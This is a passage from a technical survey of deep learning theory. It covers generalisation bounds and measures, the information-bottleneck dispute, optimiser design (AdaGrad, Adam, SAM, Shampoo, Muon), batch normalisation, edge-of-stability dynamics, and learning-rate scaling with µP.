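Theorists responded with many bounds based on the trained weights, using their norms or their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of these bounds get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training images, but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error would be about 2.7 times lower and the bounds nearly five times higher. The bounds grew because the weights moved farther from their starting values to fit the extra images. These results came from training on one image at a time,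 and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter blamed the looseness of error bounds on uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all of them. It limits the gap between training and test error for every rule in a set at once. Theorists can tighten a uniform bound by dropping rules that training never produces. Nagarajan and Kolter kept only the rules that the algorithm produces on typical training sets, the smallest set the technique allows, and still found cases where the bound is vacuous.

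Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. The first part, x₁ = 2yu, encodes the label y, which is +1 or −1, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m and m is the number of training examples. The second part, x₂, is random noise with far more than m coordinates and a squared length of about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero, takes one gradient step for each example, and ends with w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σyᵢx₂ᵢ.

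On a new input, the first part contributes w₁ · x₁ = 4y to the output. The noise in the new input is almost unrelated to w₂ and contributes little, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training input, w₂ includes that input's own noise, which adds about 32y and brings the output to about 36y. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, while keeping the labels, changes the output to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong.

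The noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound can exclude a small fraction of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. The bound must therefore cover a case where the true error is almost zero and the error on the sample is 100%, so it is close to 1 even though the classifier generalises very well.

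Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified the moved points. Its decision boundary was simple overall but bent around individual training points.

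The title of a LessWrong retrospective on this work, *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, overstates the result. The argument covers two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, but not training with explicit regularisation. The examples are artificial, and Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that ordinary deep networks behave the same way. One reviewer, in the reports published by NeurIPS (2019), did not think the claim in the paper's title was correct. The examples prove that uniform convergence can fail for a model that generalises well, but how often this happens in practice is still unknown.

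### Ranking networks

A bound that is much too large could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, because a designer could then choose the network with the lowest bound. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large test of this. They chose three options for each of seven hyperparameters, including depth, width and learning rate, and trained all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset of photographed house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

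They then used about 40 measures to rank the networks and compared each ranking with the true order of the generalisation gaps. They scored each comparison with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They also calculated an average score for groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter. The table gives some of their results. Sharpness is how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change slightly.

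| Measure | τ, all networks | Average τ, one hyperparameter changed |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound (how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Path norm (combined strength of all routes from input to output) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
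| True gap with random error of about 2 points added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound, which comes from a margin theory for networks, ranked about three in four pairs of networks in the wrong order. Sharpness did best, ranking about 74% of pairs correctly. When only one hyperparameter changed, it did slightly better than the true gap with random error added. But its score ranged from 0.82 for changes in depth to 0.15 for changes in dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

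Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because a measure can have a good average and still be wrong every time about a particular change, such as going from four layers to five. They compared settings that differed in one respect, trained ten networks for each setting, and discarded differences too small to distinguish from noise. They tested 24 measures in about 1.6 million comparisons and found that every measure always predicted the wrong direction for the effect of at least one change.

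Judging a measure by its worst case is severe, because a measure that was right about 90% of changes would still help a designer. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that no theory can hold up under every change. In their more detailed results, most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but many were wrong about most changes in depth, and every designer has to choose a depth. Changes in width usually had too little effect on the gap to test the measures, and only 328 of 4,000 such comparisons passed the noise filter.

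A measure can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten doesn't change the function such a network computes, but it may greatly change the norm of the weights.

Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect, as Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis showed in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025). They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on small pictures of clothing. On small training sets, the path norm was about 100,000 with gradient descent and about 0.1 with Adam, a popular adaptive optimiser, at the same learning rate. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm rose above 100,000 again, but the test error barely changed.

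A standard measure based on sharpness and weight norms was steadier, but its values were almost the same for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, even though these differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. This bound was fairly tight and put the three datasets in the right order. But it doesn't depend on the optimiser or on most hyperparameters, so it can't help in choosing them.

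Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results so far in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*. They used sharpness and complexity together, without a formula to combine them. They predicted that if one network is both less sharp and less complex than another, it should have a smaller generalisation gap, and they counted how often this prediction failed. One of the best of the sixteen pairs of measures they tried paired sharpness, measured with fairly large changes to the weights, with the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images. With this pair, the prediction failed in 1.5% to 3.4% of cases for four kinds of CIFAR-10 network, and in 2.1% to 6.6% when they pooled different architectures, optimisers or datasets.

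The failure rate depended heavily on the size of the weight changes. For one network, with the norm of the weights as the complexity measure, it was 49.5% for tiny changes and 3.4% for large ones. Earlier tests that used tiny changes may therefore have underrated sharpness. But even the best pair failed in 27.7% of cases for a wide network without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the activity in each layer.

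These rates exclude every comparison in which one network is sharper and the other more complex, because the method makes no prediction for them. Cheng and colleagues also measured the gap in loss, and a network with larger outputs usually has a larger loss for each confident mistake. Part of the link between output size and the gap may therefore be almost automatic.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

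Naftali Tishby and colleagues looked for an explanation in information theory. In their information-bottleneck account, a good layer keeps the information in its input that helps predict the label and discards the rest. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks and estimated how much information each layer held about the input and about the label. Both amounts rose during a short first phase, then information about the input fell during a longer second phase. They called this fall compression, attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches, and argued that it explains why deep networks generalise.

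Andrew Saxe and colleagues published contrary results in 2018. The original networks used tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow, most outputs move close to these two values. The estimation method sorts outputs into bins, so this crowding appears as a loss of information, or compression. Saxe and colleagues saw no such compression with ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit. They did see it in tanh networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. They also described linear networks that generalised well without compressing.

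Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied that the ReLU result came from poor estimates of information. Other researchers later adapted the bins to each layer's range of activity and did find compression in some ReLU networks. But a network with continuous activity and no internal randomness usually loses no information in the strict sense, so the measured compression depends on how the experimenter chooses the bins. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued in 2019 that the binned estimates instead track how tightly a layer clusters similar inputs. Clustering does happen during training, but nobody has shown that the compression Tishby described makes networks generalise.

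### Bounds that are not vacuous

Some error bounds for networks are informative. Most come from PAC-Bayes theory, which gives a guarantee for a probability distribution over networks. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a prior distribution P over the weights. After training, the analyst chooses a second distribution Q, for example the trained weights plus random noise, and measures the average training error of networks sampled from Q. In a common form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

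test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N ).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the prior P. Sharpness matters because a network in a flat region tolerates more noise, which allows a broader Q that is closer to P. As Jiang and colleagues recount, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a reasonably tight bound in 2017 by choosing Q to minimize the bound.

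Compression bounds are easier to calculate. If the analyst can compress the trained network to b bits, and the prior favours short descriptions, the divergence is about b ln 2. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, and with 50,000 images the penalty is about 15, which makes the bound vacuous. To reduce the penalty to 0.10 at 95% confidence, the network has to fit into about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. Compressing a network that far usually makes it less accurate, and the bound applies only to the compressed version.

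Language models train on much more data, so their bounds can be informative even when the compressed model takes up more bits. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, the largest with nearly a billion parameters. They described each model with a small set of adjustable numbers, which they then compressed. They also smoothed the predictions, because the usual loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct next word approaches zero. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

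But the compressed models wrote poor text. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) avoided this in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* by counting tokens (words or pieces of words) as the examples instead of whole documents. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the proof uses the mathematics of martingales, which can handle such dependence. With a thousand tokens per document, the same penalty allows a compressed model roughly a thousand times as many bits. Much milder compression was then enough to obtain informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people used in practice.

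*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) offers a reason why larger models should have smaller gaps. Its bound depends on the number of parameters per training token, the variation in loss between tokens, and the performance lost by storing the weights at lower precision. If developers split their computing budget between model size and data in the way experiments have shown to be best, the first stays roughly constant. The other two fall as models grow, so the bound tightens.

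A tight bound can still be a poor explanation of why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis examined a compression bound from 2022 and found that most of its value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and close to that network's test error. The complexity penalty hardly changed as the training set grew. The bound therefore mainly measured how well the compressed network performed and did little to explain why the original generalised.

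### Whether any design choice has followed

It is hard to find a design choice that came from one of these bounds. An analyst can calculate them only after training, when the developer has already chosen the architecture and paid for the computing. By then, a test on fresh data is the better guide, as with the spam filter. The bounds for language models favour larger models, but developers were already building those.

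The indirect influence is greater. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) reports that measures calculated for individual layers have helped researchers develop algorithms that tune each layer separately. Research on sharpness also led to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. Cheng and colleagues explain how a measure can be useful in training even if it ranks finished networks badly. For example, weight decay, which penalises large weights, often lowers test error, but the norm of the weights does not reliably predict which of two trained networks will generalise better.

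Other theorists no longer seek bounds that cover a whole hypothesis class. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) instead analyses how each training step changes a network's predictions on new data. From this analysis, Litman and Guo derive a small change to the Adam optimiser so that it updates a weight only if μ² > σ²/(b − 1), where μ is the average gradient for that weight over a batch of b examples and σ² is its variance between examples. A weight then changes only when the examples push it in a broadly consistent direction. In their tests, this change made grokking, a delayed jump from memorising to generalising, happen five times sooner and improved the fine-tuning of language models on unreliable preference data. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to practice, because researchers mostly study grokking in small artificial tasks.

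## Optimisers and normalisation: methods from theory and methods explained afterwards

Litman and Guo derived their change to Adam from a theory of training, and others had designed optimisers this way before them. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and researchers can test a new one by training the same network with it and with a rival. This makes it fairly easy to compare the theory behind a method with how well the method later performed. Some methods worked for the reasons their inventors gave, while others worked even though those reasons were wrong.

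### AdaGrad and Adam

AdaGrad came from online learning theory, which treats data as a stream. In round t, the learner chooses weights wₜ, then receives a loss function fₜ and incurs the loss fₜ(wₜ). Regret is the learner's total loss after T rounds minus the total loss of the best single choice of weights, picked with hindsight: R(T) = Σfₜ(wₜ) − min Σfₜ(w). For a spam filter that updates after every email, regret measures the extra loss from not knowing the best weights from the start. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average regret per email falls as 1/√T, so the filter eventually does about as well as the best fixed one. Such guarantees hold for any sequence of emails, even one that a spammer chooses, provided each loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys.

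Ordinary gradient descent already achieves regret of order √T. In 2011 John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer looked for step sizes that would make the regret bound smaller, and found that each weight should have its own:

change in weight i = −η gᵢ / √(sum of all squared gradients of weight i so far),

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ is the current gradient. Suppose one word appears in all 10,000 emails and another in only 100, and each appearance produces a gradient of size 1. The divisors are 100 and 10, so the rare word's weight now moves ten times as far when the word appears. This makes sense because the filter has had fewer chances to learn about that word.

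If every weight has the same allowed range D, AdaGrad's regret is at most √2 · D · Σᵢ√(Σₜ gₜ,ᵢ²). This bound is never more than √2 times the corresponding bound for the best single step size, and it can be far smaller when most features are rare. AdaGrad is therefore as clear an example of a method derived from theory as AdaBoost.

AdaGrad suits neural networks less well. The sum in the divisor only grows, so the steps can become tiny long before the network is trained. In a lecture course, Geoffrey Hinton proposed replacing the sum with a moving average that gives older gradients less and less weight. This method, RMSProp, had no regret bound. In 2014 Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba added a moving average of the gradients themselves, called momentum, and named the result Adam. They also published a proof that Adam's regret grows no faster than √T.

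Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed in 2018 that the proof was wrong. Their counterexample has a single weight x, which must stay between −1 and 1. In one version, the loss is 3x in every third round and −x in the other two. The total over three rounds is x, so the best choice is −1. Suppose Adam runs without momentum, and its average of squared gradients keeps 10% of its old value each round. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of this average, which the large gradient raises, so that gradient moves x by only about −1.05 times the learning rate. The next two gradients move x by +0.76 and +0.97 times the learning rate. Each cycle therefore raises x, which ends at 1, the worst possible value.

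Kingma and Ba's proof had assumed that the effective step size never grows. That is true of AdaGrad, whose divisor never shrinks, but not of Adam. Reddi and colleagues offered a corrected version, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest average so far. Most practitioners kept using Adam, which they had adopted because it trained networks quickly with little tuning. The counterexample had also used an unusually short memory. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved that, on a fixed problem, Adam converges at least to the neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero, if its memory of squared gradients is long enough for that problem.

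Adam's separate step sizes come from regret theory, which deserves credit for the idea. Adam worked even though its own convergence theorem was false, so that theorem doesn't explain Adam's success.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

PAC-Bayes bounds favour flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, built a training method on this idea. They proved that for any radius ρ, with high probability and under some technical conditions,

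true loss at w ≤ (highest training loss within distance ρ of w) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²),

where h is an increasing function. Their method, usually called SAM, minimises the right-hand side, with ordinary weight decay in place of h.

For example, in one dimension, the loss near the bottom of a valley with curvature a rises by ½ax² at distance x. The highest loss within ρ = 0.05 of the bottom is 0.125 above the floor if the curvature is 100, but only 0.00125 above it if the curvature is 1. SAM's objective is therefore lower in the gentler valley, even if that valley's floor is 0.1 higher.

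Finding the exact worst point in a space of millions of weights would take too long, so each SAM update approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of examples and move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient of the same batch at that point, go back to w, and use this second gradient for an ordinary downhill step.

Each SAM update needs two gradient calculations instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. To compensate, Foret and colleagues let the standard CIFAR training runs go through the data twice as many times, but SAM still did better. It reduced the test error of one wide network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. On ImageNet, it reduced the best error of ResNet-152, a 152-layer image network, from 20.3% to 18.4%. The gains were smaller for networks that already used strong regularisation. For example, the best CIFAR-100 error fell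 only from 10.6% to 10.3%. The largest gain came when Foret and colleagues corrupted 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels. Ordinary training then reached 26.2% test accuracy, while SAM reached 77.9%.

SAM also found flatter solutions, as intended. In one network, the largest curvature at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) found in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the bound does not explain the gains.

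The PAC-Bayes argument behind SAM concerns the average loss under random changes to the weights. Foret and colleagues replaced that average with the worst case, which only makes the bound looser. If the bound explained SAM's success, adding random noise to the weights during training should help, and so should searching for the worst change over the whole training set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried both and saw little improvement. Only a third version, which finds a separate worst change for each batch of 128 examples, helped substantially. The bound is loosest for this version, so ranking the three methods by the bound would put the most effective one last.

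The design of the successful version was partly due to hardware. Foret and colleagues split each batch across several processors and, for convenience, let each one compute its own uphill step. They found that smaller groups of examples gave lower test error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed the theory more closely by searching for the worst point with ten steps instead of one, but got no noticeable improvement.

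They also found flatter solutions that generalised worse. A network trained with SAM on batches of 1,024 was flatter than one trained normally on batches of 128, but its test error was higher on both CIFAR-10 (6.80% against 6.17%) and CIFAR-100 (28.31% against 25.06%). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) extended the tests to transformers, the networks behind language models, and found that sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) identified two-layer networks for which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, yet algorithms that reduce sharpness still find solutions that generalise well. Something other than flatness must explain the algorithms'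 success in those cases. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that SAM changes which of the many perfect fits training reaches, and they proved this for a simplified linear network.

SAM's most promising recent use depends on a more direct argument. Developers usually pretrain a language model on general text and then fine-tune it for particular tasks, but fine-tuning can make the model lose some of its earlier abilities. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the loss on the pretraining text rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of curvatures. Flatter models should therefore forget less. This argument requires no assumption about how flatness relates to error on new data.

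They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the loss on the original text rose by about 0.5 after standard pretraining and by about 0.1 after SAM. The SAM models had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss, so a developer who looked only at that loss would have rejected them. Doubling the computation throughout pretraining also turned out to be unnecessary. Watts and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and used SAM only for a further 50 billion tokens. Compared with the standard recipe for that stage, this reduced forgetting by 31% after training on mathematics problems, and by 40% when they compressed the weights to 4 bits each.

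### Shampoo and Muon

AdaGrad gives each weight its own step size, but weights also interact. The full version of AdaGrad accounts for this with a matrix that has an entry for every pair of weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the matrix would have a trillion entries. In 2018 Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer, one of AdaGrad's inventors, proposed Shampoo, which makes do with two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices and still has a regret bound. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give the modern form. If G is the matrix of gradients for a layer, the original choice of exponents gives the update

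ΔW = −η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4),

where L and R are moving averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG. A small constant added to each keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying the gradient by matrices like these is called preconditioning, and it evens out the progress in steep and shallow directions.

Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse noticed in 2024 that Shampoo becomes much simpler without the averaging. We can write any matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, which breaks it into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Then GGᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, so L^(−1/4) contributes a factor of Σ^(−1/2), and R^(−1/4) contributes another. These cancel Σ and leave ΔW = −ηUVᵀ, which keeps the directions of the gradient but makes all their strengths equal. If a gradient has singular values of 10 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while this update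 moves equally far in both.

The same formula follows from an argument about matrix norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, so limiting the spectral norm of an update limits how much it can change the layer's output. To a first approximation, an update −O lowers the loss by Σσᵢuᵢᵀ O vᵢ, where the σᵢ are the singular values of G and uᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding singular vectors. If O has a spectral norm of at most 1, each uᵢᵀ O vᵢ is at most 1. O = UVᵀ makes them all equal to 1, so to this approximation it lowers the loss as much as any update within that limit can.

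Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released later in 2024, applies this idea to the moving average of the gradients. Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon scales the matrix M down and then repeatedly replaces it with aM + bM(MᵀM) + cM(MᵀM)². This changes each singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. With a = 15/8, b = −5/4 and c = 3/8, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.79, then 0.98, then 1.00. Muon uses other coefficients that are less exact but raise small values faster, and it stops after five rounds. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Muon normally handles only the matrices inside the network, while Adam trains the input and output layers.

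Researchers initially reported that Muon and several other new optimisers trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the version of Adam that had become standard. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that many of these comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. They made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a popular training recipe for a 100-million-parameter model.

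They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately on models of 130 to 520 million parameters. For each rival, they calculated how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. By this measure, no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were all matrix-based, including Muon, Shampoo's descendant SOAP, and an older method called Kron. These have different update rules but gave similar speedups, which suggests that preconditioning with matrices matters more than the precise formula. Muon was fastest with moderate amounts of data, but SOAP and Kron overtook it with much more data per parameter.

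Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast, and its average score on standard benchmarks was 66.98%, compared with AdamW's 67.15%. Extrapolating the trend, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a standard amount of data.

Qiu and colleagues replied that the larger models had the wrong settings. Large models are too expensive to tune thoroughly, so researchers extrapolate settings from small ones, and a rule that suits AdamW may not suit Muon. Small mistakes matter because loss falls so slowly with added compute that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. Qiu and colleagues used µP, a set of rules for scaling learning rates with network width, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed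 about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team instead scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a rule that works for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 times at the largest size.

This reply is persuasive but does not fully settle the matter. Wen and colleagues had also used fitted curves to adjust their settings for model size, but at 1.2 billion parameters they checked those curves with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings could have been worse than they realised. But their comparison covered up to eight times as much data per parameter as Qiu and colleagues' main one. The two groups agree that a well-tuned AdamW is much harder to beat than the early reports implied, and both tested only models far smaller than the largest in use.

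Developers of very large models have nonetheless adopted Muon. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in 2025, with a variant that adds a safeguard against unstable attention layers. It then continued training from that base model to produce Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 in 2025. The leading American companies have generally not disclosed their optimisers, so we can't tell how common Muon is among the strongest models. Regret bounds and matrix norms led to an optimiser that developers used for some of their most expensive training runs, which is the best case so far of theory improving the training of large neural networks.

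### Batch normalisation and the alchemy dispute

Batch normalisation had the opposite history. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, and it quickly became standard in image networks. The method takes each unit's values over the current batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four examples become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then applies a scale and a shift that it learns in training. With this step and some related changes, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading ImageNet network in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

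Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". When training changes the early layers of a network, it also changes the distribution of inputs to the later layers, which then have to adapt. In their account, fixing the mean and spread of each unit's activity reduces this disruption. Many researchers repeated this intuitive explanation, but there was little direct evidence for it.

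Ali Rahimi used batch normalisation as an example in a speech at the field's main conference in December 2017, while accepting an award with Benjamin Recht for earlier work. He said that machine learning had become "alchemy", and asked for a theorem or an experiment to show that batch normalisation reduces internal covariate shift, or that reducing it speeds up training. He conceded that alchemists had also produced useful things, including advances in metallurgy and glassmaking, but he wanted sturdier foundations for systems that affect health care and public debate.

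Yann LeCun, whose group had built the digit-reading networks of the 1990s, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that useful inventions often come before the theory, as the steam engine did. He also warned that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was lacking, even though the networks had produced good results.

In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation works by keeping the distributions of a network's activity stable. They trained an image network with batch normalisation and added random noise to each unit's activity immediately after the normalisation step. They changed the noise's mean and spread at every training step to bring back the shifting distributions. The noisy network's activity was less stable than that of a network without any normalisation, but it still trained almost as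 fast as the ordinary normalised network and faster than the unnormalised one. Stable distributions therefore can't be the main reason batch normalisation works.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient at one point remains a good guide over a longer step. They supported this with measurements and with proofs for a simplified setting. Other normalisation methods gave similar benefits, even when they did not keep the distributions of layer inputs stable.

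Rahimi was right to doubt the explanation, which failed its first serious test. But engineers who waited for a correct one would have gone without the method for years, so LeCun was right to defend its use. Later analysis helped researchers replace batch normalisation. Andrew Brock and colleagues listed its separate effects, such as keeping signals from growing as they pass through many layers, and reproduced them by other means. In 2021 their networks without normalisation matched the accuracy of a leading ImageNet model while training up to 8.7 times as fast. Much of this work was still trial and error, but it depended on knowing what batch normalisation did.

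### The edge of stability

Predicting how an optimiser will behave requires a theory of the path that training takes. The standard theory starts with the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηS)x at each step. With η = 0.01 and S = 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. With S = 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x moves further away. The threshold is S = 2/η, here 200, so textbook guarantees assume that the curvature stays below it.

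Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that this assumption fails for neural networks. They trained on the full dataset at every step and tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. It rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness started to rise again, towards the new value of 2/η, which is 300.

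A learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout training would make training slow. One small network took 3,700 steps this way instead of 1,000. When a standard image network was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness climbed from 6.3 to more than 2,200, so a safe learning rate would have been impractically low.

Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why training does not blow up. Suppose the weights oscillate by a distance x on either side of a point, along the most curved direction u. The gradient is then approximately

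∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term changes sign with each jump, so it averages out. The last term does not average out, because x² is always positive, so it pushes the weights towards regions of lower sharpness. Larger oscillations therefore reduce the sharpness until the oscillations shrink again. Textbook analyses leave out this effect because they stop at the second-order terms, and ∇S is third-order.

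Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this insight into numerical predictions. They ignore the individual jumps and write an equation for the smoothed path:

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillations. This is the version for a single unstable direction. They do not fit σ² to the data. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η it must stop rising, and only one value of σ² achieves that, namely 2(−∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖². The theory therefore predicts how much the weights will oscillate as well as where they will go.

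They tested the equations on six kinds of network, including transformers, with a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The predicted path generally stayed close to the real one for long periods, and the predicted loss curves and oscillations also matched. This is strong evidence, because a wrong theory's predictions would soon have drifted from the measurements. The predictions were worse with large learning rates and with ReLU units, whose sudden change of slope at zero breaks the smoothness the equations assume.

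The same approach gives a better account of RMSProp than regret theory did. Once RMSProp starts to oscillate, the oscillations supply much of the squared gradient in its divisor, and they are largest where the curvature is high. RMSProp thus adapts to curvature without calculating it. Cohen and Damian's group also showed that it steers towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. When they removed this steering from their equations, the sharpness rose and training slowed. They also found that the step sizes RMSProp settles on are less efficient than a simpler rule would allow, especially at low learning rates. This finding could guide the design of a better optimiser, but they did not build one.

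The practical results are modest so far. Solving the equations takes far more computation than ordinary training, so they are useful for understanding optimisers but not for training networks. They also cover only training on the full dataset without momentum, whereas developers train large models on random batches and nearly always use momentum. Simon and colleagues add that nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

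The clearest practical advice comes from the work on forgetting. If the learning rate limits sharpness, a higher rate during pretraining should give a flatter model that forgets less during fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues tested this on models with 60 million parameters and found that higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretraining loss worse. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets sharpness rise again, so shortening this phase should also reduce forgetting. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best results after fine-tuning. The theory predicted only the direction of these effects, not their size, because the models used AdamW and random batches, for which the exact 2/η limit does not hold.

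## Choosing learning rates for large models from the theory of wide networks

The dispute over Muon was about how to choose settings for models that are too expensive to tune. Copying a small model's learning rate is risky. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple networks on CIFAR-10 with standard settings. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten as the width, the number of units in each layer, grew from 256 to 8,192. The narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results when used on the widest network.

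Their remedy, hyperparameter transfer, was to tune a small model and use a stated rule to apply its settings to a large one. The rule, called the maximal update parametrisation (µP), came from the theory of infinitely wide networks.

### Why the learning rate should fall with width

A unit in a hidden layer with n inputs has the output Σwᵢxᵢ. Before training, the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs, so positive and negative terms partly cancel. If each input has a size of about 1, the sum is about √n times the size of a typical weight. Initial weights of size 1/√n therefore keep the output at about 1, whatever the width.

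After an update, the terms no longer cancel. The gradient for each weight is a multiple of that weight's input, so when the network sees the same example again, all n changes push the output in the same direction. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so it moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η. One step therefore changes the output by about ηn, and η must shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep this change the same at every width.

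For example, here is the step from width 256 to width 4,096:

| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, same learning rate | Width 4,096, µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of initial weights | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
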